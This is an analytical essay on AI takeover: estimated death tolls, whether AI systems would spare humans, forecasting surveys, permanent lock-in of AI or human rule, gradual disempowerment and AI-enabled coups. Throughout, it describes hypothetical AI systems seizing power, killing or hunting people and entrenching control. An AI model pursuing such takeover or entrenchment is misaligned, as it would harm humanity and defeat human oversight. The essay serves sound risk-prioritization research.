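The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects an average of 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

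Industrial expansion is the largest part of the estimate. AI systems with full control of the Earth might build factories, power plants and computers so fast that they boiled the oceans or dismantled the biosphere. If nothing in their goals favored keeping people alive, Greenblatt thinks everyone would die as a side effect. He puts the chance that they have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would be enough at 80%. Together these give a 68% chance that people are spared, so expansion would kill a large share of people in about 30% of takeovers. He lowers this to 25%, partly because the motive might be strong and partly because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. The 25% includes the 15% of takeovers in which expansion kills everyone.

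The result depends mostly on the 85% figure. A commenter on the notes who accepted the general argument put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, gives a 90% chance that expansion kills a large share of people.

Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In an earlier online discussion, he gave a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill literally everyone. He later revised this to perhaps a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99% of people. His 25% estimate for extinction is therefore a partial return to his first view.

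### What it would cost to spare people

Both sides of this argument agree that a powerful AI would have to give up almost nothing to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month. Some distant galaxies would move out of reach during that delay because the universe is expanding, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use. Keeping people only as digital copies might reduce the loss to a trillionth.

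Eliezer Yudkowsky gives similarly small numbers in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. But he denies that needing so little makes people likely to survive. Bernard Arnault has $170 billion, and $77 is the same share of his fortune as Earth's share of sunlight, but he won't give a stranger $77 unless he wants to. Similarly, Yudkowsky expects an AI that places no value on people's survival to use the sunlight for something else.

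Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gives another reason in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who had built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. Killing people might be easier than watching them forever. One commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person and still use only a negligible share of its resources.

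The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also replied to Soares, pointing out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that most people and societies would be willing to spend more than that on a huge range of aims, including preserving the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. He thought an AI might well give some slight weight to the civilization that created it. If sparing people took so small a share of its resources, even a slight preference would decide whether they survived, although it could be a preference for people to die.

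Christiano's argument seems stronger than the comparison with Arnault in one respect. A stranger's request for $77 is one of billions that Arnault could grant, whereas people would be much more prominent to an AI trained on their writing. But this wouldn't necessarily make the AI kind to them. Greenblatt's 4% for AI systems that want people dead comes partly from the possibility that training gives them strange preferences about humans in particular.

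Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that AIs would be slightly kind to humans in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI could care a little about people in many ways, and they think very few of these would leave people living well. It might edit humans to suit its other preferences, as people might edit parasites out of nature if they could. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or move digitized minds into a simulation and let the first to master it become dictators.

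Some of these outcomes have survivors, so part of the dispute is about what counts as survival. Soares does not count a future as survival if the AI replaces people with an improved imitation of them. He also says he can't rule out with high confidence that humanity gets a small future, perhaps on an asteroid turned into a computer. He has spent little time on the question because he cares far more about who controls the rest of the universe.

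An AI with a slight motive to spare people might still not act on it. Greenblatt suggests it might be too impatient to accept a delay, might be racing other AI systems, or might never get around to such a minor aim. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AI systems as a group would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but one of them could lose most of its share. Soares expects a single AI to win too quickly for such a contest to develop.

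### Why the death toll might be close to none or all

An average death rate of 50% could mean that half of all people die in every AI takeover, or that everyone dies in half of them. Most of Greenblatt's critics think the second is closer to the truth.

The writer John Clark Levin compares AI takeovers to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles leaves about half the passengers alive. He thinks an AI that could kill half of humanity could usually kill everyone. People would also fight back if the oceans were about to boil, so they would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Once armies, hospitals and power grids had failed, deaths could rise very suddenly.

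Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny group of captive survivors, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That figure follows if "takeover" covers only the first two outcomes and the second kills half of all people on average, because (29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) is about 89%.

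This calculation excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 20 of his 63 percentage points, expected deaths would fall to 58%, not far from Greenblatt's figure. Much of the apparent gap between their estimates may therefore come from differences in which events they call takeovers.

MacAskill is more optimistic about survival. Commenting on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he estimated that if humanity lost control to AI, it would have a more than 50% chance of surviving beyond 2100, and perhaps 80% or higher. He argued that sustaining all of today's civilization would take about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that only a small fraction of AI systems would need a reason to do it. They might keep people alive to honor promises made to win human allies, for example,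 or to study humans scientifically.

MacAskill's figures cover a wider range of events than Greenblatt's, which cover only the seizure of effectively all power. MacAskill thinks that in most cases where people lose control, they will feel fairly comfortable about it. In the same discussion, a commenter called Linch agreed with most of MacAskill's view but found a death toll of around 35% implausible. Linch thought death tolls under 5% and over 95% were both more likely, even in very violent takeovers.

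| Estimate | Event | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI seizes effectively all power | 25% | 50% |
| Levin | Superintelligent AI kills more than 1% of people | 78%, including a tiny remnant | 89% |
| MacAskill | People lose control, perhaps willingly | Under 50%, perhaps 20% or less, by 2100 | Not given |

### Survivors who face an adversary

Rodriguez thought extinction unlikely mainly because every separate group of survivors would have to die out. Plagues and wars end, so a group that gets through the first years has escaped that danger, but a hostile AI could keep looking for survivors.

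Suppose an AI finds and destroys each group of survivors with a probability of 5% a year. With 8 groups, there is an even chance that all of them are gone after 49 years. With 80 groups, that point comes after 93 years, and with 800, after 138. Having ten times as many groups adds only about 45 years. To hold out indefinitely, the survivors would have to found new groups at a rate of more than 5% a year, and human populations rarely grow even half that fast. The AI might also get better at finding them.

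The 5% figure is only an illustration, and an AI might have no interest in hunting anyone. But if it did spare people, it would probably spare most groups together. Every group's fate depends on the same AI's goals, so very low and very high death tolls are more likely than after a natural disaster.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization, makes a related objection to the RAND study. Conquerors seldom need to kill most of the people they conquer. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. Even including deaths from the previous five days of fighting, the total was well under 0.1%. An AI that had gained control without killing most people could kill everyone later, by any method and over any length of time. RAND's finding that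 it is hard to kill everyone at once is therefore weak evidence about the risk after a takeover.

Extinction could follow a takeover, but the objection doesn't show that it probably would. Vermeer's team lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the aim of causing it, control of the physical systems that could do it, the ability to get human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without people. Until machines can maintain their own power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself.

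The conquest of the Americas is the closest historical parallel to an AI takeover, because the conquerors stayed and kept imposing forced labor on the survivors. Mexican settlements that made cochineal, a red dye, did better than others, probably because the Spanish needed their skill. People might have similar protection in the first years after a takeover, while AI systems still needed their work. They would lose it once robots could do all of that work, and their survival would then depend on how much the AI valued it.

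### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is one of the few surveys with separate questions about catastrophe and extinction. According to Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, it had about 170 participants, half of them experts on particular risks and half superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They first forecast alone, then debated within their own group and finally with the other group, revising their answers as they went. Many spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

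The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined, and the tournament's full results give those for AI and nuclear war.

| Cause, by 2100 | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
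|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Any | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.07% | 2% |

The last column divides one median by another, so it may not match what any single forecaster believed. Still, both groups evidently thought a catastrophe caused by AI was several times more likely to end in extinction than one caused by nuclear war. One would expect this if they were thinking of an AI that kept acting against survivors.

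The two groups also disagreed more about extinction than about mass death. Clancy used their answers to estimate the yearly danger from advanced biotechnology, which AI could help people misuse. The experts' figures implied about 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters', but 140 times the risk of extinction.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because participants made them before the release of ChatGPT and many underestimated how fast AI would improve. The newest comparable figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe of the same size, but the forecasts were conditional on how quickly AI progresses up to 2030.

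| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Some doubted that AI would ever kill 10% of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050.

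The experts' 10% for rapid progress is slightly below the 12% from 2022, even though AI has improved greatly since then. The panels and questions differed, so this is only weak evidence that experts have become less worried. The published highlights do not include a forecast of extinction.

Other recent surveys use thresholds too low or too broad to show how many people would survive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. But harm could count as catastrophic if it killed a million people, about one in 8,000, or if it caused a loss of $100 billion.

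The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, has the opposite problem because it combines extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in one question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered that question.

Public figures often leave it just as unclear how many people would survive when they give their p(doom), the chance that AI brings disaster. Some use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) collected several estimates. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave 10–20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10–25%, Elon Musk about 20% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI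 Labs, considered doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton called all such numbers wild guesses.

Suppose two people both put p(doom), meaning the chance of an AI takeover, at 20%. The first accepts Greenblatt's estimate, so their 20% consists of a 5% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of a takeover with survivors. The second accepts Levin's, so theirs consists of a nearly 16% chance that almost nobody is left and a chance of just over 4% that a larger population survives.

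## Whether people could regain control after losing it to AI

The survivors of an AI takeover could grow in number and wealth for centuries without regaining any say over their future. Plague survivors can farm the land of the dead without anyone having to give anything up, but survivors of a takeover would have to win control back from the AI systems that held it, and having more children or factories might not help. The Guaraní in the Jesuit missions, for example, more than tripled in number while priests governed them.

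Economic growth can make a loss of control harder to notice. Suppose people and AI systems each receive half of the world's income, and that people's income then grows by 2% a year and the AI systems' by 20%. After 50 years people are 2.7 times as rich, but they receive only 0.03% of the total. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "relative disempowerment". In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

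### What kind of power people would lose

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two meanings of power. Power-to is the capacity to do things, while power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. This argument concerns power-to, so AI systems could gain a great deal of power without people losing any.

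Bales describes three ways people might lose power. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives, because they lack food, shelter or friendships. Disenfranchisement means humanity has lost its influence over where civilization goes. Population and output figures can show at most that incapacitation has ended. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. These people might live well, but they would have no say in nearly all of what civilization did.

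Whether AI systems would do any of this depends largely on how broad their goals are. A trading system that has to give advice on one trade within the next minute would gain little from ruling the world. But a system that tries to make as much money as possible, forever, could use every available resource and might treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales also assumes that people fail to give AI systems goals that respect human wellbeing.

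AI systems would have reason to rule people only within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Weaker systems couldn't do it, and much stronger ones would gain little from human labor and have little to fear from human resistance. Within the zone, trade might still serve AI systems better than force, because people could fight back with the AI systems they still controlled or ally with a rival AI. But even systems too strong to have reason to rule people could ruin their lives by taking the resources they live on. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have unlimited ambitions, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

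AI systems might stop interfering in people's daily lives, but only once people could no longer threaten them. People would therefore recover from domination but not from disenfranchisement.

### The case for permanence

No ruler has ever kept power forever, so anyone who expects AI rule to be permanent has to explain what would be different. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave the most detailed explanation in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work people can. They argued that institutions run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

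A regime with a 1% chance of losing power each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. Even if it removed most causes of change, a single remaining cause with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would probably end it within a few tens of thousands of years.

AI rulers would not lose power by dying of old age, because they could move to new hardware when the old wore out. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But a ruler who lived much longer would also have more time to change his mind. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give up power, though he thinks it unlikely, partly because a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees.

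An immortal ruler's goals might also drift. To prevent this, a world power could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, then store exact copies in several places. The AIs enforcing the constitution day to day would learn and change, so the regime would sometimes reload a stored copy to check on them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Keeping several copies protects well against random damage. If each of five copies independently has a 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most are corrupt is about 1 in 100,000.

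A copy of an AI has the same faults as the original. An AI that had seized power against its developers' intentions would also be evidence that nobody yet knew how to set an AI's goals reliably, and it might have the same trouble with its own successors. It could then either stop improving or risk creating a successor that replaced it.

The subjects of a regime with fixed goals could still overthrow it, but AI might make that harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can ignore orders, but AI replacements might always obey. AI surveillance might also identify the organizers of a revolt before it began. MacAskill thinks a later regime might not need surveillance, because it could design new generations to approve of it.

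The remaining possibility is that rivals from outside could end an AI's control. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that permanent values would require one power to take over everywhere, which he doubts will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. But the Earth will stay habitable for only about that long, so this would be little comfort to the people living here.

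MacAskill responds that rivals could coexist forever if none could conquer another. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only as much energy as the Sun produces in minutes or hours, so settlement could begin soon after AI speeds up technology. Hutchinson tentatively expects later, faster probes to overtake the first ones, though she accepts that very rapid technological progress could change this.

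A regime would not need all these protections at the start. It might secure itself for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If that risk stays at 10% in each period, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever.

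### Whether new rulers would be human

Hutchinson doubts that anyone can predictably affect the very distant future, because most attempts at lasting influence fade, often within years and especially over centuries. New technology has repeatedly shifted the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring new technology unusually fast. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names this lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

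MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't show that upheaval will continue. He compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. He thinks technology will stop overturning governments once people or AI systems have found nearly everything there is to discover. Hutchinson wonders whether she should trust her intuition about a world that AI has made unrecognizable. Both could be right if rulers fall easily during the first rush of new technology and hardly ever afterward.

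But rulers can lose power without the people they defeated regaining it. Pope Innocent III's crusade of 1209–1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Popes have since lost the power to launch such crusades, yet the medieval Cathar church never returned. Similarly, if one AI system overthrew another, people would just have a new ruler. Their loss of control would be permanent if they never won any of the later struggles, even if no AI system kept its power or its goals.

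People's chances of regaining control over a long period depend on whether they keep falling further behind AI systems. Suppose power changes hands every 200 years, and people have a 1% chance of regaining it each time. They would have a 50% chance of regaining it within about 14,000 years, and would almost certainly do so within a million. If their chance halved with each change because AI systems kept improving, their total chance would be only about 2%, however long they waited. Competition between AI systems helps people most while people still have something that one side needs, such as labor, factories or weapons.

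### Gradual loss and rule by a few people

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to keep people prosperous or to listen to them. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes can already be less attentive to their citizens.

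Each step toward handing control to AI makes the next harder to resist. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and the winner can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising. People stop training for work they expect AI to do, so they would lack the skills to take it back. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could become effectively irreversible even if no AI system ever sought power.

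David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gives the English monarchy as a precedent in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Kings went from having absolute power to being figureheads, and none of the many governments since has given that power back. But England did restore its monarchy in 1660, eleven years after abolishing it, so people can sometimes reverse a loss of power if they act early.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe processes that speed up the loss of control but not those that would slow it. People who lost work or status to AI would organize against it, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over its use. China and the European Union also have different laws and institutions from the United States, so one region might keep control that another had lost. Jedlička argues that the loss of control could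 even reverse.

Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12 and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in 1830–34, but he accepts that these revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. The rioters also lived in a country that still needed workers and soldiers, and resistance seems most likely to succeed before AI can replace them.

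Differences between countries might not last either. Suppose one country keeps people in charge and grows by 3% a year, while its rivals hand over decisions to AI and grow by 10%. If their economies start out the same size, after 20 years the first country's will be about a quarter the size of each rival's. To keep people in charge for long, it would probably need an agreement with the others. The gradual route therefore looks the easiest to reverse in its early years, but it might end up as hard to reverse as a takeover. No single event would warn people that they were losing the chance to reverse it.

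A small group of people could also use AI to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do this, and that even established democracies are at risk. These rulers would have many of the same tools as an AI regime, including machines that never refuse an order. But they would age unless AI made it possible to stop aging, and their heirs might want something different. Humans would also still hold power, so a ruler who changed their mind could give it back.

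There are also reasons to expect human rulers to keep power. MacAskill thinks people who seek absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and they would have more to gain from keeping it if they could live for thousands of years. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that AI systems with their own goals could also take power for themselves, because someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it with force and can't easily have other people watch over it.

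Rule by a few people still looks more reversible than an AI takeover, especially in its first decades, when the rulers would need some human helpers and might die. Once they had immortality, loyal machines and no rivals, their rule would be almost as hard to reverse as an AI takeover.

### How good a future run by AI would be

MacAskill expects AI to spread to the stars in essentially all cases where it disempowers humanity. The long-run loss therefore depends on how good an AI civilization would be, as well as on whether people regained control. Let c be the chance that they regain it with their former prospects intact. Let a be the value of a future that AI runs permanently, divided by the value of one that people run. If extinction leaves nothing of value, then:

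**Relative long-run loss = (1 − c) × (1 − a)**

| Value of an AI-run future (a) | No chance of regaining control | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (worse than nothing) | 150% | 135% | 75% |
| 0 (worthless) | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 (half as good) | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 1 (as good) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If people have little chance of regaining control, the result depends mostly on a, and estimates of a differ enormously.

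In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts, and that a future missing just one of them could be worthless. Minds that never got bored, for instance, might repeat one pleasant experience forever. An AI with only roughly human values could therefore produce almost nothing that people would recognize as good. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill also thinks the best possible future is a very narrow target, but one that people could easily miss too. If people would achieve 10% of what was possible and AI 5%, the ratio *a* would be 0.5, even though both would have missed at least 90% of what was possible.

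In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly chosen person would. He argues that current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people, although training future ones to do profitable work on their own could make them less nice.

However, an AI that would seize power differs from the average AI. A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that a takeover is itself evidence of bad values, and that we know much less about the values of future AI than about those of people. Suppose that, on some scale of goodness, people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If values follow a bell curve and only the worst 5% of each group would seize power, the people who did so would average about −2 and the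 AI systems about −5. AI could therefore be better than people on average, while the AI systems that seized power were worse than the people who would. Another commenter recalled that several people who had considered the question earlier concluded that human rule was probably better in expectation.

Consciousness could matter as much as values. If AI systems felt nothing, a civilization made up only of them would contain no happiness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they are conscious, and that their future would be 80% as good as a human one if they are and 5% as good if they aren't, perhaps because they keep some happy people alive. Then a is about 0.43. Conscious AI systems could also suffer in enormous numbers, so a could be negative.

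Bales suggests that if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the say. He adds that this wouldn't make it a good idea to create them. Existing people have their own interests and could lose a great deal even in an AI civilization full of happy minds.

Some people think a comfortable life without power would be nearly as good as one with it. *Levels of Doom*, a 2025 forum post, suggests they think this because many people already feel both powerless and content. The post would call a future good for humanity only if people who wanted to could become as capable as the AI systems, with no upper limit on how much they mattered.

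An AI takeover could also be worse than extinction, even if the AI civilization contained no suffering. Like Grilo, MacAskill thinks another species might replace humans, with a better than even chance if most other mammals survived. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Together, these figures give about a 75% chance that another civilization would take humanity's place. If that civilization were as good as ours, extinction would lose a quarter of the future's expected value, while a worthless AI civilization that kept all others out would eliminate all of it. On these assumptions, a permanent AI takeover is worse than extinction unless the AI-run future is at least 75% as good as a human one.

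## How recovery assumptions change the ranking of AI risks

Anyone with a limited budget for protecting the long-run future has to compare disasters that differ in both likelihood and lasting damage. The relative long-run loss, 1 − R × s, measures that damage on a single scale. If a catastrophe has a relative loss of 15%, cutting its probability by 1 percentage point does as much good as cutting extinction risk by 0.15 points, so it takes a cut of about 7 points to match a 1-point cut in extinction risk. The table gives the relative loss for several values of R and s, with this break-even ratio in brackets.

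| Recovery probability (R) | s = 1 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.67 | s = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% (100) | 11% (9) | 34% (3.0) | 84% (1.2) |
| 0.95 | 5% (20) | 15% (7) | 36% (2.8) | 85% (1.2) |
| 0.70 | 30% (3.3) | 37% (2.7) | 53% (1.9) | 89% (1.1) |

The second-attempt ratio, s, is 1 if the rebuilt civilization has the same prospects as today's. It is 0.9 if survivors face a 10% risk from AI a second time, and 0.67 if the second AI transition is riskier than the first and people's values are somewhat worse. Arepo's pessimistic example, in which depleted resources make progress 16 times slower, gives about 0.16.

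The chance of recovery (R) matters most when a rebuilt civilization would almost certainly succeed (s close to 1). If s is 1, raising R from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the break-even ratio from 20 to 100. If s is 0.16, raising R from 0.70 to 0.99 makes little difference, because even a rebuilt civilization would probably fail.

The break-even ratio compares how much probability people can remove from each risk, which may not match how likely the disasters are. If the same money would remove a tenth of either risk, then with R at 0.95 and s at 0.9, preventing the catastrophe is the better choice when it is more than 7 times as likely as extinction. But if each percentage point costs the same to remove, preventing extinction is the better choice however likely the other catastrophe is, because the loss from that catastrophe is below 100%. A percentage point is often cheaper to remove from a likelier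 disaster, since there is more probability to remove.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median forecasts imply that a nuclear catastrophe with survivors was about 14 times as likely as extinction by nuclear war, and that an AI catastrophe with survivors was 3 times as likely as extinction by AI. If survivable catastrophes caused an average of 15% of the long-run loss from extinction, the nuclear ones would carry about twice the expected loss of nuclear extinction, while the AI ones would carry less than half that of AI extinction. However, the tournament counted any event that killed more than 10% of people as a catastrophe, and many of these would not destroy industry. If only one in five led to a collapse and the rest did no lasting harm, the average loss would be 3%, and extinction would carry the larger expected loss for both nuclear war and AI.

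### Extinction compared with loss of control

Some of the survivable AI catastrophes in those forecasts would be takeovers, which need a different formula. The relative loss from losing control to AI is (1 − c) × (1 − a), where c is the chance that people regain control and a is the value of an AI-run future compared with a human one. This formula doesn't include R or s, so better evidence about recovery can change how non-extinction catastrophes rank against extinction and loss of control, but not how those two rank against each other.

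If an AI takeover kills everyone, the AI systems would probably go on to build a civilization, so the loss would be 1 − a instead of 100%. If a is 0.5 and c is 10%, the loss is 50% when a takeover kills everyone and 45% when it leaves survivors. The two outcomes differ little for the long-run future, although the difference is enormous for the people alive at the time. The loss is 100% only if extinction leaves no successor, for example when an engineered pandemic causes it.

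The next table uses invented probabilities, which stay the same in every row. It is based on an R of 0.95 and the assumption that people never regain control from AI. Each figure is a probability multiplied by a relative loss, in percentage points.

| Beliefs | Extinction with no successor (1% likely) | AI takeover (8% likely) | Collapse with survivors (10% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s is 1, and an AI-run future is 90% as good as a human one | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
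| s is 1, and an AI-run future is worthless | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| s is 0.16, and an AI-run future is half as good as a human one | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Three people who agree on how likely each disaster is could still each rank a different one first if they make different assumptions about recovery. The figures measure only the size of each problem, so money could still be better spent on a smaller problem if it is easier to reduce.

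### The case for extinction first

Parfit's comparison gives a simple reason to concentrate on extinction, provided that R and s are both close to 1.

Hutchinson argued in May 2026 for a different reason, which is that most attempts to shape the distant future fade, but the effect of preventing extinction in the next decade could last indefinitely. Suppose a political reform makes the world 10% better and has a 1% chance of disappearing each century. It would last about 10,000 years on average, so it would be worth about 1,000 years of today's civilization. If preventing extinction secures a million years of civilization at today's level, it is worth about a thousand times as much as the reform.

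This reasoning also affects priorities within AI safety. Hutchinson would favor work on reducing the risks from AI-enabled biological weapons and from AI systems with their own goals over work on stopping people from misusing AI to gain power. An AI's goals might leave no place for people, whereas human rulers usually want other people to survive.

In a comment on Hutchinson's post, Ben Millwood argued that preventing extinction now has a huge long-run effect only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there, because otherwise extinction is merely delayed. Thorstad (2022) reached a related conclusion in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, arguing that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it.

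Suppose we value the future by the number of centuries humanity survives, and every century carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, removing it for this century raises the expected value of the future from 4 centuries to 5. If it is 1%, removing it for this century raises the expected value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases. But if the risk is 20% this century and zero for the rest of a million years, removing it gains 2,000 centuries.

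People who expect the danger of extinction to end often point to space settlement, since no single disaster could then reach everyone. Millwood thinks the distances between settlements might also protect whatever values and institutions the settlers took with them. That possibility makes it harder to argue that humanity can survive forever but a dictatorship cannot, though he accepts that someone could reasonably believe this.

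Vasco Grilo raised another doubt in the same discussion, using the example of the European Union's ban on keeping hens in battery cages. Even if the ban lasts forever, he thinks campaigners only brought it forward by perhaps 3 to 10 years, because it would have come eventually. People who help bring about a permanent change may therefore not have a permanent effect themselves. The same objection applies to work against extinction if someone else would have prevented the extinction in time.

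### The case for control first

Hutchinson wrote her post because many people who share her concern for the distant future had shifted their attention toward other risks, especially extreme concentrations of power. She found three good reasons for the change. AI models now understand brief, vague requests well, so AI with completely alien goals seems less likely than it did ten years ago. AI is improving slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. The US federal government has been more hostile to safety legislation, and less respectful of the separation of powers, than she would have expected.

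She also suspected that some of the change had weaker reasons behind it. Concern about concentrated power appeals to more people than concern about extinction, so a growing movement has a reason to emphasize it. She ended up unsure but inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more weight than before.

MacAskill went much further in his reply to Hutchinson. He put the chance that an event by 2100 stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at less than 1%, and the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-run value of civilization at more than 50%. Because he is almost certain there will be a future, he sees AI safety work as being about who guides it.

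The ranking depends on the size of each event's effect as well as its probability, because the first event destroys everything and the second might change little. If the chances are exactly 1% and 50%, the second event matters more when it changes the value of the future by more than 2% on average, which is a low bar. But people also have to be able to predict which changes would be good. MacAskill accepts that a change is less likely to be both meaningful and predictable than just meaningful, though not by enough to reverse his conclusion.

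He also thinks this work is neglected. He estimates that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labor, adjusted for quality, as efforts to stop people from using AI to concentrate power. Respondents to a survey he ran at a meeting on existential security in February ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first among nine causes, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably unrepresentative.

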